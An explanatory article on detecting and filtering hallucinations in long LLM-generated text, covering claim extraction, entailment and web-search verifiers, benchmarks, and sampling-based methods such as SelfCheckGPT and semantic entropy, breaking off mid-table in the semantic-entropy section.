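# Detecting and filtering hallucinations in long generated text

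## What counts as a hallucination in a long text, and how filtering works

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce *hallucinations*, which are statements that the evidence does not support, such as an invented court case, a wrong dose or a plausible detail that nobody mentioned. A hallucination spoils the whole of a one-line answer, but in a longer text, such as a research summary or a doctor's note of a visit, it usually appears among supported statements, sometimes in the same sentence. Hallucination filters are programs that look for the unsupported statements in such a text and remove or change them. They also make mistakes, and some of what they remove is correct.

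### Two kinds of evidence

Evidence can mean a particular document, such as an article to be summarised or the transcript of a medical appointment, or it can mean general knowledge about the world, as found in reference works, journals and the web. A sentence can agree with one kind of evidence and not the other. For example, if a newspaper article wrongly gives 1899 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened, a summary that repeats the date agrees with its source but is false. If the summary gives the correct year, 1889, it is true, but the article does not support it.

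The right test depends on the task. A clinical note should record what happened during the appointment, so the transcript is the evidence to check it against, and a remark that nobody made is an error even if it is medically sensible. An answer to an open question with no source document can only be checked against world knowledge.

The names for the two vary. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* distinguishes "factual" hallucinations, which conflict with real-world information, from "faithful" ones, which contradict the input or stray from the user's instructions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of difficult conversations, uses "in-context" for the test against a document and "in-parameter" for the test against what a model learned in training. Because it is hard to check a statement against training data, researchers usually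 check it against world knowledge instead. Fan and colleagues also object that the in-context test partly measures whether a model keeps to the given document when told to. This objection is fair when ranking models but matters less for a filter, because an invented symptom misleads a clinician whatever caused it.

An unsupported claim can still be true. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had a model with web search label the names, dates and citations in long answers as supported, not supported or lacking enough information, and counted both of the last two labels as hallucinations. Under this rule, a true but obscure fact counts as a hallucination if the search fails to find it. Most filters work this way because a checker can use only the evidence it finds. Error rates from studies with different rules are therefore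 not directly comparable.

An *omission* is content that the reader needs and the source contains, but the final text lacks. HKU Business School classifies missing requirements as faithful hallucination, but omissions and hallucinations need different tools, because a program that checks each sentence in a text cannot detect a missing sentence. The model may have left the content out of its draft, which calls for a better draft, or the filter may have removed correct content from the draft, which calls for a better filter. The second kind is a *filter-caused omission*. A reader of the finished text cannot tell the two kinds apart.

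### Why length matters

Say that each claim, meaning each single factual statement, has a 3% chance of being wrong, and that errors are independent of one another. The chance that a 30-claim answer contains no error at all is 0.97 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 40%. So the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.97^30 ≈ 0.60,

or about 60%. At 10 claims it is 26%, and at 100 claims 95%. To bring the 30-claim answer down to a 5% chance of any error, the rate per claim would have to fall to about 0.17%.

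This is why a single label for the whole text is of little use. Obeso and colleagues point out that earlier detection work dealt mostly with answers of a sentence or two that held one claim, so "correct" or "incorrect" was enough. A rule that rejects any text containing an error would reject most long answers, and would discard 29 good claims to remove one bad one.

The independence assumption does not hold, though, because a model writes each sentence as a continuation of everything before it. Once it has written a wrong diagnosis, later sentences tend to build on it. *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* calls this *hallucination snowballing* and proposes catching bad segments during writing and having the model regenerate them. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in conversations, where hallucinations became more frequent in later turns as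 early errors carried forward.

As a toy example, suppose the chance of error is 3% per claim until the first error and 20% for every claim after it. The chance of at least one error in 30 claims is still 60%, the same as with a constant 3% rate, because the rates differ only after the first error. But the expected number of errors rises from 0.9 to 2.6. The average error rate in such texts is therefore 8.7%, and using that rate in the independence formula gives a 93% chance of at least one error, far above the actual 60%. When errors cluster this way, fewer texts contain errors than the formula predicts, but those that do contain more of them on average.

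Describing a system therefore takes two numbers, the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses that contain an error. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering models up to the first GPT-5 generation, reports both. For the older model o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim. The average response had nearly nine claims, so if errors were independent, about 70% of responses would contain one. For GPT-5 in its thinking mode, 4.5% of claims were incorrect and 4.8% of responses had a major incorrect claim, compared with about 29% if errors were independent. The clustering of errors in the same responses does not explain the whole gap, because the response figure counts only major errors and the claim figure counts all of them.

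### How often current models do it

Whether 3% per claim is realistic depends heavily on the questions. On HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated at a rate of about 30% with web search and about 60% without it. Opus 4.5 was then among the strongest models available, and its result with web search was the best of any model tested.

The benchmark measures hallucination against the sources that the tested model itself cites. It has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by further questions from a second model playing the user. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge then extracts the claims, fetches the full text of the cited pages or PDFs, and checks whether each reference exists and is correct and whether its content supports the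 claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. Programming answers rarely include citations, so the judge instead checks the whole response for invented packages and functions. In one example, a model claimed that a test called SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". Checking the citation alone would not have caught the error, because the cited paper is real and the citation is accurate, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

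The 30% rate comes from niche and demanding material, which Fan and colleagues chose because easier tests no longer separate the models, so it doesn't describe everyday use. They note that on LongFact, an older set of prompts for long factual answers, GPT-5 models got down to around 1% without browsing. Their judge is also fallible. On roughly 120 claims about research papers, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the content, while the two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

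Newer models make fewer factual errors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had a factual error rate roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on three sets of prompts chosen because models often get them wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer errors again, on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. In both cases, the useful result is the drop in the error rate on hard prompts. OpenAI warns that the rates themselves don't represent ordinary use.

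### One note through the filter

In an invented example, a woman sees her doctor about a dry cough that has lasted three weeks. The doctor suspects that her blood-pressure drug, lisinopril, is the cause, switches her to losartan 25 mg, orders a chest X-ray and asks her to come back in two weeks. She also mentions that penicillin gave her spots as a child, that she quit smoking "the year before Covid", and that her father died of lung cancer. A language model drafts a note from the transcript of the appointment, and a filter checks the draft against the transcript.

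The filter first splits the draft into claims, ten in this case. A *verifier*, the component that checks claims against evidence, then gives each claim a *support score*, here between 0 and 1. A higher score means better support, but a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean the claim has an 80% chance of being right. The filter compares each score with a *threshold*, set here at 0.5, and *flags* every claim that scores below it.

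| Claim in the draft | In the transcript | Score | Flagged? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry cough for three weeks | Yes | 0.96 | No | Correctly kept |
| No fever | Yes | 0.92 | No | Correctly kept |
| No shortness of breath | Nobody raised it | 0.21 | Yes | Hallucination caught |
| Takes lisinopril 10 mg daily | Yes | 0.94 | No | Correctly kept |
| Reports penicillin allergy | Yes, as "spots" | 0.43 | Yes | False alarm |
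| Stopped smoking in 2019 | Yes, as "the year before Covid" | 0.38 | Yes | False alarm |
| Lungs clear | Yes | 0.76 | No | Correctly kept |
| Chest X-ray normal | Ordered, no result yet | 0.45 | Yes | Hallucination caught |
| Lisinopril replaced with losartan 50 mg | The dose was 25 mg | 0.81 | No | Hallucination missed |
| Return in two weeks | Yes | 0.93 | No | Correctly kept |

How to handle a flagged claim is a separate choice. Some filters replace it with words from the source, rewrite it or send it to a person. This filter deletes it, then joins the remaining text: "Dry cough for three weeks, no fever. Takes lisinopril 10 mg daily. Lungs clear. Lisinopril replaced with losartan 50 mg. Return in two weeks."

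The note reads smoothly, so a reader can't tell that an allergy is missing. The filter caused that omission and also removed the smoking history. The father's lung cancer is missing because the model never put it in the draft, so checking the ten claims could not have restored it. The X-ray is missing for both reasons. The filter was right to delete "normal", but the draft never recorded that the doctor had ordered an X-ray, so the finished note doesn't mention one.

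The table covers every possible outcome for a claim, and the usual measures are ratios of its counts. *Recall* is the share of all hallucinations that the filter flags, here two of three (67%). *Precision* is the share of flagged claims that are hallucinations, here two of four (50%). A *false alarm* is a supported claim that the filter flags. The filter flags two of the seven supported claims, so the false-alarm rate is 29%. (Some papers use "false positive" for the opposite mistake, an unsupported claim that the checker accepts.) *Retention* is the share of the original claims that remain after filtering, here six of ten (60%).

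A perfect filter would have retained only seven of the ten claims, and the six that this filter kept include the wrong dose. Retention also gives every claim the same weight. The filter reduced the share of wrong claims from three in ten to one in six, but a doctor about to prescribe an antibiotic would still be safer with the unfiltered draft.

Changing the threshold does not fix this note. Lowering it to 0.40 restores the allergy but also the false X-ray result. Raising it to 0.85 removes the wrong dose but also the finding that the lungs were clear.

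Real detectors make the same kinds of error, and the balance between them depends on how common hallucinations are. Obeso and colleagues tested their labelling system, Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, by planting errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. It caught 729 of the 904 errors, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities (names, dates and the like) that they had left unchanged. They built the system to produce training data, not to filter text, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, but these rates can still illustrate the effect. In a text with 1,000 entities, 300 of them wrong, a detector with these rates would flag about 242 wrong entities and 111 correct ones, a precision of 69%. If only 30 were wrong, it would flag about 24 wrong entities and 153 correct ones, and precision would drop to 14%.

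Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides this. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of fact-checking for language models, caution that standard classification measures can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. In the text with 30 wrong entities, a detector that never flagged anything would be 97% accurate. The detector Obeso and colleagues tested would be about 84% accurate, and a filter that deleted everything it flagged would delete more than six correct entities for each wrong one.

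## Splitting a text into claims and checking them against evidence

A draft arrives as prose, so a filter has to turn it into claims before it can check anything, and mistakes at this step carry through to all the later ones. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern that most later systems follow. They asked three language models for short biographies of 183 people, had annotators break each biography into "atomic facts" (short sentences with one piece of information each), and had other annotators check every fact against Wikipedia. An answer's FActScore is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports:

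FActScore = supported facts / all facts in the answer

The version of ChatGPT available at the time scored 58%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71%. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average. Of these sentences, 40% mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on one of them would have been wrong about part of it.

Min and colleagues built the score to grade models. They automated it by having a language model check each fact against Wikipedia passages, and the automated scores came within 2% of the human ones. That is accurate enough to rank models, but wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out in an average. A filter acts on each verdict separately, so an accurate average score doesn't show that a checker is good enough for filtering.

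### From prose to claims

FActScore extracts claims from everything in the text, which works for biographies because they consist almost entirely of facts. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argue in *VERISCORE* that most long answers also contain advice, opinions, hypotheticals and comparisons. One answer in their tests likened betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero cape. No evidence could support this comparison, so a filter that treated it as a claim would probably flag it and delete a harmless explanation.

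The VeriScore system extracts only verifiable claims. A verifiable claim describes a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it, such as time and place. The extractor reads each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace "he" or "the film" with a name. On text written by GPT-4, it found 2.3 claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 in short stories. SAFE, an earlier checker, had extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number". Annotators who compared the two systems' claims preferred VeriScore's in 93% of judgements.

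Strict selection can let errors through, though, because a filter checks only the claims it extracts. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, measured how much extraction misses in 396 long answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. They broke sentences into separate pieces of information, marked each as verifiable or not, and looked for it in the extracted claims. VeriScore's claims covered only 56% of the verifiable pieces. SAFE's covered 87%, but also about three-quarters of the unverifiable ones. The 44% that VeriScore missed may have little effect on an average score, but in a filter it would reach the reader unchecked.

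Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, covered 88% of the verifiable pieces and left out 89% of the unverifiable ones. (They used GPT-4o to mark the pieces and the coverage, and agreed with 97% of its coverage labels when they reviewed 80 sentences by hand.) Claimify works through a text sentence by sentence, in three steps:

1. **Selection.** A language model reads the sentence with its neighbours and the user's question. It drops the sentence if nothing in it is verifiable, and otherwise rewrites it to keep only the verifiable part.
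2. **Disambiguation.** The model resolves pronouns, vague references and ambiguous grammar, if the context settles them. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" might mean that both companies did both things, or one each. If readers would probably not agree on the meaning, Claimify sets the whole sentence aside.
3. **Splitting.** The model divides what remains into claims that make sense alone, and puts context that it has added in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

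Selection contributed most; removing it lowered the combined coverage score from 84% to 54%. Disambiguation sets aside up to 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model, and these get no verdict. Anyone building a filter on Claimify must decide whether to let them through unchecked or treat them as suspect.

Splitting has no natural stopping point. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags can be split into one claim for each state, but it can also be split further, until one of the claims is "California exists". Splitting too far also produces overlapping claims. From one sentence about Longwood House, SAFE produced separate claims that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. Each overlapping claim gives the verifier another chance to wrongly flag the same words.

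Metropolitansky and Larson therefore use three tests instead of checking whether claims are as small as possible. A claim passes the *entailment* test if it must be true whenever the original text is true, so this test catches claims that the extractor invented. Claims from Claimify and VeriScore passed about 99% of the time, compared with 97% for SAFE and 89% for another method, DnD. *Coverage* is the test for lost content described above. A claim passes the *decontextualisation* test if it includes enough context to stand alone.

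People disagree about how much context a claim needs, so Metropolitansky and Larson test whether adding context changes the verdict. They write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on both versions, and compare the verdicts. With Google as the search engine, the verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for 12% to 13% of the other methods' claims. Some of these differences may be noise, since two searches can return different pages, but the methods' results are close and none of them has solved the problem. Xu, Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty when generating training data for *JointCQ* (2025), a system that writes claims and search queries together. Only 62% of their candidate claims passed the context test at the first attempt, compared with more than 90% for each of the other tests.

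### How a bad split misleads the verifier

Suppose the doctor in the earlier example also told the patient he would send her to a lung specialist if the X-ray was clear and she was still coughing in two weeks. The draft note records this correctly: "If the X-ray is clear and the cough persists, he will refer her to a lung specialist." A crude extractor resolves the pronouns but splits the sentence at its commas and conjunctions.

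| Claim after the split | In the transcript | Verdict | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The X-ray is clear | No result yet | Unsupported | Deletes it |
| The cough persists | Yes, three weeks so far | Supported | Keeps it |
| The doctor will refer her to a lung specialist | Mentioned, with conditions | Supported | Keeps it |

The note now reads: "The cough persists. The doctor will refer her to a lung specialist." The draft was right, but the filtered note contains a promise the doctor never made. The verifier's first verdict was correct, since the transcript contains no X-ray result, but the draft contained no claim that there was one. Its third verdict was too lenient, but the extractor had already removed the words that would have shown the error.

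Checking whether the sentence entails each claim would have caught this before verification, because a sentence that begins with "if" doesn't assert its condition. The sentence should be kept as a single claim with both conditions attached.

Removing context from a claim can also make a true statement look false when the evidence comes from the web. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence saying that John Smith expressed support for government regulation during a podcast about electric vehicles. An extractor reduces it to "John Smith supports government regulations". A search then finds that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and the verifier rejects the claim even though the original sentence was true.

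Two recent systems are designed to keep this context without rewriting each claim as a longer sentence. *TriQua* (2026) stores a claim as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches qualifiers to it, so a condition could stay with the referral it belongs to. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) splits the claim to find evidence, then rescores that evidence against the full claim. In the example above, the rescoring would compare the doctor's words with the whole conditional sentence.

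### Words, claims, sentences or whole answers

A filter can only act on what the verifier has judged. If the verifier judges the whole answer, the filter can block it, ask for a new one or choose between drafts. If it judges each sentence, the filter can delete individual sentences, but a typical ChatGPT sentence contains 4.4 facts, so deleting one to remove a wrong fact would also discard three or four others. Judging each claim is more precise, but claims are often reworded from the original text, so the filter has to find the words each claim came from. In their tests, Xu and colleagues matched each claim to the sentence closest in meaning and dropped matches below a minimum similarity, which locates the sentence but not the wrong words in it.

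Detectors that mark *spans* (runs of words) avoid this problem because they label the draft itself. Their main source of training and test data is the benchmark *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and a language model answers from them. Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 tasks to six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2, and collected 17,790 responses. About a third of the tasks were questions with three retrieved passages, a third were descriptions of businesses based on Yelp data and reviews, and a third were news summaries. Two annotators read each response and marked every span that the source didn't support, and a third annotator reviewed the cases where they differed considerably.

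They sorted the spans into four types, based on whether the span conflicts with the source or adds something baseless, and whether the error is evident or subtle. Baseless additions were much more common than conflicts. At least one hallucination appeared in 43% of the responses, ranging from about 30% of the summaries and answers to 69% of the business descriptions. The annotators counted any statement missing from the source as a hallucination, even if it might be true, but gave the possibly true ones an extra label so that others could apply a looser rule.

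Spans are harder to agree on than whole responses. The two annotators agreed 92% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination but only 79% on the spans. Detectors show a similar gap. Niu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on their data, and its F1 score was 79% on whole responses but 53% on spans. (F1 combines precision and recall into one figure that is high only if both are.)

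*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's original annotators missed a substantial number of hallucinated spans, and uses two re-annotated versions of the test data. If a detector finds an error that the annotators missed, it counts as a false alarm under the original labels, so precision measured on those labels may be too low. The data is also old, and the responses are short, averaging 131 words. RAGTruth is therefore better for comparing detectors than for predicting how well one will do on a long answer from a current model.

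### Checking against a given source

Of the common verifiers, an *entailment model* needs the least compute. It is a small model that takes a passage and a statement and gives separate probabilities that the passage supports the statement, contradicts it, or does neither. The probability of support can be used directly as the support score. These models work best with short passages, because they are more likely to miss the one relevant sentence in a long document.

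Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, deal with this by reading the source at several scales. Their system, HallDetect, cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which makes at most 31 passages, and compares each claim with every passage. It then takes the strongest support and the strongest contradiction, wherever each occurs:

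claim score = highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction

In their example, a news story quotes the mayor praising a transit plan, and a summary claims that she opposed it. With their illustrative probabilities, the best support for this claim is 0.18, the strongest contradiction is 0.86, and the score is −0.68. The summary also claims that the new stations will have underground parking, which the story never mentions. That claim has support of 0.06, contradiction of 0.21 and a score of −0.15.

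HallDetect flags the whole answer if any claim scores zero or below. The contradiction doesn't have to be confident, although Oukelmoun and colleagues describe the rule as flagging an answer that contains one confidently contradicted claim. The parking claim would trigger the flag by itself, with a contradiction probability of only 0.21. That answer should be flagged, but a correct claim with weak evidence on both sides would also trigger the flag.

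The rule gives high recall but lowers precision. On QAGS-CNN/DM, a set of news summaries with human labels, HallDetect caught 96% to 100% of the unfaithful summaries, depending on which model extracted the claims, and its precision was 58% to 64%. When the same entailment model checked each whole summary against the whole article, recall was 52% and precision was 83%. On TofuEval, a set of dialogue summaries, HallDetect's precision was only 21% to 22%, so nearly four in five of the summaries it flagged were faithful.

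False alarms become more common as texts get longer. If a verifier wrongly finds a contradiction in 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, then a rule that flags any answer with at least one contradiction will flag 40% of error-free answers with 10 claims and 79% of those with 30. HallDetect avoids the higher rate only because it extracts at most ten claims, which leaves the rest of a long answer unchecked. Its claim scores are more useful to a filter than its overall verdict because they identify the suspect claim and the relevant source passage.

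#### Trained detectors

Ordinary entailment data contains few cases in which a statement depends on several parts of a document. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a way to generate such cases with GPT-4. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only in combination. It then writes a document that includes all of these sentences, and other documents that each leave one out. The full document supports the claim, but the similar documents with a missing sentence usually don't. A small model trained on 14,000 such examples and 21,000 ordinary ones has to learn to check every fact in a sentence.

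The best MiniCheck model has only 770 million parameters, but it matched GPT-4's accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten human-labelled datasets, at a small fraction of the cost. It checked whole sentences without first splitting them into claims. HallDetect, by contrast, had much higher recall after splitting, but Oukelmoun and colleagues also changed how their system reads the source, so their comparison can't show which change helped. They also didn't compare HallDetect with MiniCheck. Splitting may help a general entailment model more than one trained to check several facts together. Either way, a filter needs some form of splitting to delete only part of a sentence.

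*LettuceDetect* (2025) presents a detector that labels each token (a word or part of a word) as supported or not, so it marks unsupported spans directly. The detector's training data comes from RAGTruth, according to *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026). It uses ModernBERT, a model that reads and labels text but doesn't write it. *Turk-LettuceDetect* (2025), which adapts the method to Turkish, notes that ModernBERT can take in long documents, unlike older models of this type.

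A detector trained on one dataset may learn patterns specific to it. *RAGognizer* (2026) compares LettuceDetect with a larger, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck on four question-answering datasets. The comparison uses AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | RAGTruth (questions) | RAGognize | HaluEval (questions) | HDM-Bench |
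|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect (large) | 91.9% | 65.8% | 77.0% | 60.9% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 63.1% | 83.5% | 81.4% | 71.7% |

LettuceDetect is far ahead of the other detectors on RAGTruth, the benchmark it was trained on, but behind on the other three. Someone choosing a detector for medical notes or legal summaries would therefore learn little from its RAGTruth result and would need to test detectors on a labelled sample of their own texts.

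#### Language models as judges

The simplest verifier to set up is a general language model that is given the source and the draft and asked for the unsupported parts. Niu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4-turbo on RAGTruth. The model caught 98% of the responses that contained a hallucination, but only 47% of the responses it flagged contained one. When they asked for the exact spans, precision was 18%, so a filter that deleted these spans would have removed far more correct text than incorrect text. A much smaller Llama 2 model that they trained had a precision of 77% on responses and 56% on spans.

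Newer judges do better when they get one claim and a short list of evidence. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, on 93 claims for which the search results were sufficient to decide, and its verdicts agreed with human ones 91% of the time. They conclude that the main weakness now lies in the earlier steps of extracting claims and searching for evidence. The sample is small and excludes claims with unclear evidence, so 91% is probably the upper end of what the judge achieves in use.

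#### Recent results on natural errors

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests five detectors, including a language-model judge and a specially trained model, on four datasets. On HaluEval, which uses artificial errors, all five had F1 scores above 0.8, and the trained model reached 0.996. On datasets of errors that models made naturally while answering from documents, every detector scored below 0.7. Results on artificial errors are therefore a poor guide to how well a filter will work on natural ones.

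F1 was also 0.09 to 0.23 lower for sources longer than 5,000 characters than for shorter ones. That is under a thousand words, and the transcript of a medical appointment can easily be longer.

Larger models don't necessarily detect hallucinations better. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) has a separate open model read the text and trains a detector on that model's internal signals. Across seven models, AUROC on RAGTruth ranged only from 81.4% to 83.7%, even though the largest model had 18 times as many parameters as the smallest. The best F1 was 0.717, lower than the 0.787 that Niu and colleagues' Llama 2 detector scored on the full RAGTruth test set in 2024, so scores on this benchmark have not risen steadily.

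### Checking against the web

When there is no source document, the system has to find the evidence first. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (2024), extended the FActScore approach from Wikipedia to Google. It splits an answer into facts, rewrites each one to remove vague references, and drops those it classifies as irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, a language model writes a search query, reads the results and refines the query. The model then classifies the fact as supported or unsupported by the results. Metropolitansky and Larson's reproduction uses five queries per fact, with three results each.

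*FactAlign* (2024) repeats SAFE's procedure with Wikipedia in place of Google and gets somewhat different verdicts. The number of supported facts per answer correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but the number of unsupported facts, which are the ones a filter acts on, correlated at only 0.82.

SAFE is also expensive because it makes several model calls for every fact. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, found that much of this work went into checking bad claims. In one 19-sentence answer, they judged 39 of SAFE's 57 claims faulty, mostly because they were vague or repeated one another. One answer is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but the faults match those Song and colleagues found.

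FaStfact changes each stage of the process:

1. A language model extracts claims from a long stretch of the answer at once, so it can see when a later sentence repeats an earlier one.
2. In the same pass, the model labels each claim from memory as supported, unsupported, irrelevant or uncertain. If the label is definite and the model gives it a high enough probability, FaStfact accepts the label and skips the search.
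3. For the remaining claims, the system searches the web and downloads whole pages, with an average of about 7,000 words each. Earlier checkers read only the short preview that a search engine shows under each link, about 24 words.
4. The system picks out the most relevant parts of these pages, and the model judges the claim against them.

Wan and colleagues compared five checkers, all running on the same language model, on human-annotated answers from a set of 400. The score in the table combines the share of supported claims with a measure of whether the number of supported claims is close to the number annotators found in the answer. The score based on the human labels was 0.792.

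| Checker | Tokens per answer | Score (human: 0.792) |
|---|---|---|
| FacTool | 4,480 | 0.987 |
| FaStfact | 5,615 | 0.780 |
| ExpertQA | 7,893 | 0.919 |
| VeriScore | 22,848 | 0.899 |
| SAFE | 49,622 | 0.960 |

FaStfact used about a ninth of SAFE's tokens and came closest to the human score, while the other four methods overestimated how factual the answers were. Its average was close partly because its errors cancelled out. It scored biographies too high (0.677, against 0.522 from the human labels) and a set of open-ended questions and essays too low (0.774, against 0.889). The annotators also seem to have worked by correcting FaStfact's list of claims, which would favour it. Its verdicts matched the human ones on 93% of individual claims, and on 87.5% of those in biographies, counting only whether a claim was supported, unsupported or irrelevant.

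Skipping the search is reasonable for well-known facts, but if the checker learned the same popular misconception as the model that wrote the answer, it may confirm the error with high confidence without looking it up. Outside evidence was supposed to remove this risk. Skipping the search also doesn't work for a document like the clinical note, because the checker's training data can't include the dose a doctor prescribed that morning.

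Other systems save computation by combining steps. JointCQ produces each claim together with a separate search query, so the claim can keep its full context while the query stays short. When Xu and colleagues searched with the claims instead of the queries, the F1 score for finding hallucinated sentences fell by 4.8 points. On ANAH, a set of English and Chinese answers, JointCQ classified 74% of whole answers correctly, compared with 71% for FacTool, and used about 5 model calls per answer, compared with 13. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), VeriFastScore gives the answer and the collected evidence to an 8-billion-parameter model that extracts and checks all the claims in roughly one pass, and its scores correlate strongly with those of VeriScore.

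### Where verification fails

**Missing evidence.** Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 3%. Almost all the rest had at least one part that the results neither confirmed nor contradicted. A filter that deleted every unsupported claim would have removed 144 claims, only nine of which the results contradicted. Deleting only those nine would have kept any invented detail that the web doesn't mention.

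Systems differ in how they treat inconclusive claims, often without drawing attention to it. VeriScore counts them as unsupported, while Xu and colleagues count them as free of hallucination when they calculate JointCQ's accuracy. Reading whole pages helps when the preview cuts off the answer, but not when the subject is obscure, and even Wikipedia has this problem. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts that annotators had marked as unsupported and found that three were annotation errors, typically because the information wasn't on the person's own page. In one case, it was on the page of the newspaper where he had worked.

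**Inference across sentences.** Sometimes a verifier has to combine several sentences to check a claim. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a radio discussion in which one speaker reports that airlines blame delays on weather and labour problems. Another replies that these are within the airlines' control, but then adds, "Weather, I understand", and tells the airlines to sort out their labour problems. A summary states that experts disagree with the airlines about both. The start of the reply seems to support this, and only the next few words show that the speaker accepts the weather excuse. A verifier that compares the claim with one sentence at a time can easily misjudge it.

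It can also be unclear whether a source supports a claim that has to be inferred from it. In the clinical example, "stopped smoking in 2019" follows from "the year before Covid", but a verifier needs the pandemic's start date to make the connection. RAGTruth classifies inferred details that go beyond the source as "subtle", and the detectors that Niu and colleagues tested found subtle errors less often than evident ones. People may also disagree about whether a reasonable clinical inference counts as support.

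A partly true statement can get a higher support score because most of its words match the evidence. One of the biographies that Min and colleagues checked named a baseball player as his league's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been Pitcher of the Week. In RAGTruth, a response recommends having a 3D ultrasound "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The source gives that range for the scan but says that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks.

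VeriScore and MiniCheck both count a statement as supported only if every part of it is. This is the right rule for detection, but it doesn't identify which part of a statement is wrong, which the filter needs to know to remove only the error. In the clinical note, the missed error was in the dose of the new drug, while the drug itself was correct. Deleting the claim would have removed both the drug and the dose, whereas a span detector could have marked only "50 mg".

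## Detecting errors without outside evidence

Some detectors can be used when there is no source document and a web search finds nothing useful or costs too much. They estimate how certain the model was of each statement and use that estimate as the support score. They can therefore miss errors that the model produces with confidence.

### Asking the model again

Language models choose each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) describes how this variation relates to what a model knows. After the words "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability because its training data mentions him so often. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the model may well pick a different one next time. Facts that a model has learned well therefore tend to recur across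 answers, while invented details vary.

SelfCheckGPT takes a draft and samples 20 more answers to the same prompt, then measures how well each sentence of the draft agrees with them. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of measuring agreement: text similarity, multiple-choice questions, word counts, an entailment model, and a language model used as a judge. The judge worked best. It says whether each sample supports the sentence, and the score is the share of samples that don't:

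inconsistency = samples that do not support the sentence / all samples

If 17 of the 20 samples support a sentence, its inconsistency is 0.15, which corresponds to a support score of 0.85.

The researchers tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people, after labelling all 1,908 sentences by hand. Because 73% of the sentences contained an error, guessing which ones were faulty would give an average precision of about 73% across thresholds. The judge reached 93%. A harder test was to find the sentences that were entirely wrong, leaving out passages that GPT-3 had invented from start to finish. Guessing would score 30% on this test, while the judge scored 53%, the entailment model 45%, and the best measure based on GPT-3's own word probabilities 39%.

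The samples are an imperfect substitute for evidence. When Manakul and colleagues gave the judge the first paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article instead of the samples, its score on the harder test rose from 53% to 65%.

### Semantic entropy

A sampled biography may leave out the subject's school simply because it covers other things. SelfCheckGPT's judge counts that as a lack of support, even if the model knows the school perfectly well. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a method whose long-form version avoids this by asking about each claim directly:

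1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. For each claim, it writes one or more questions that the claim would answer.
3. The original model answers each question several times.
4. An entailment check groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one entails the other.
5. The system calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

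If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p,

summed over all the groups. Suppose a travel guide written by a model gives opening years for the Eiffel Tower and for a bridge in a small town. The model then answers a question about each of them ten times. Nine answers agree about the tower and one differs, while the answers about the bridge name three different years.

| Split of ten answers | Calculation | Entropy |
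|---|---|---|
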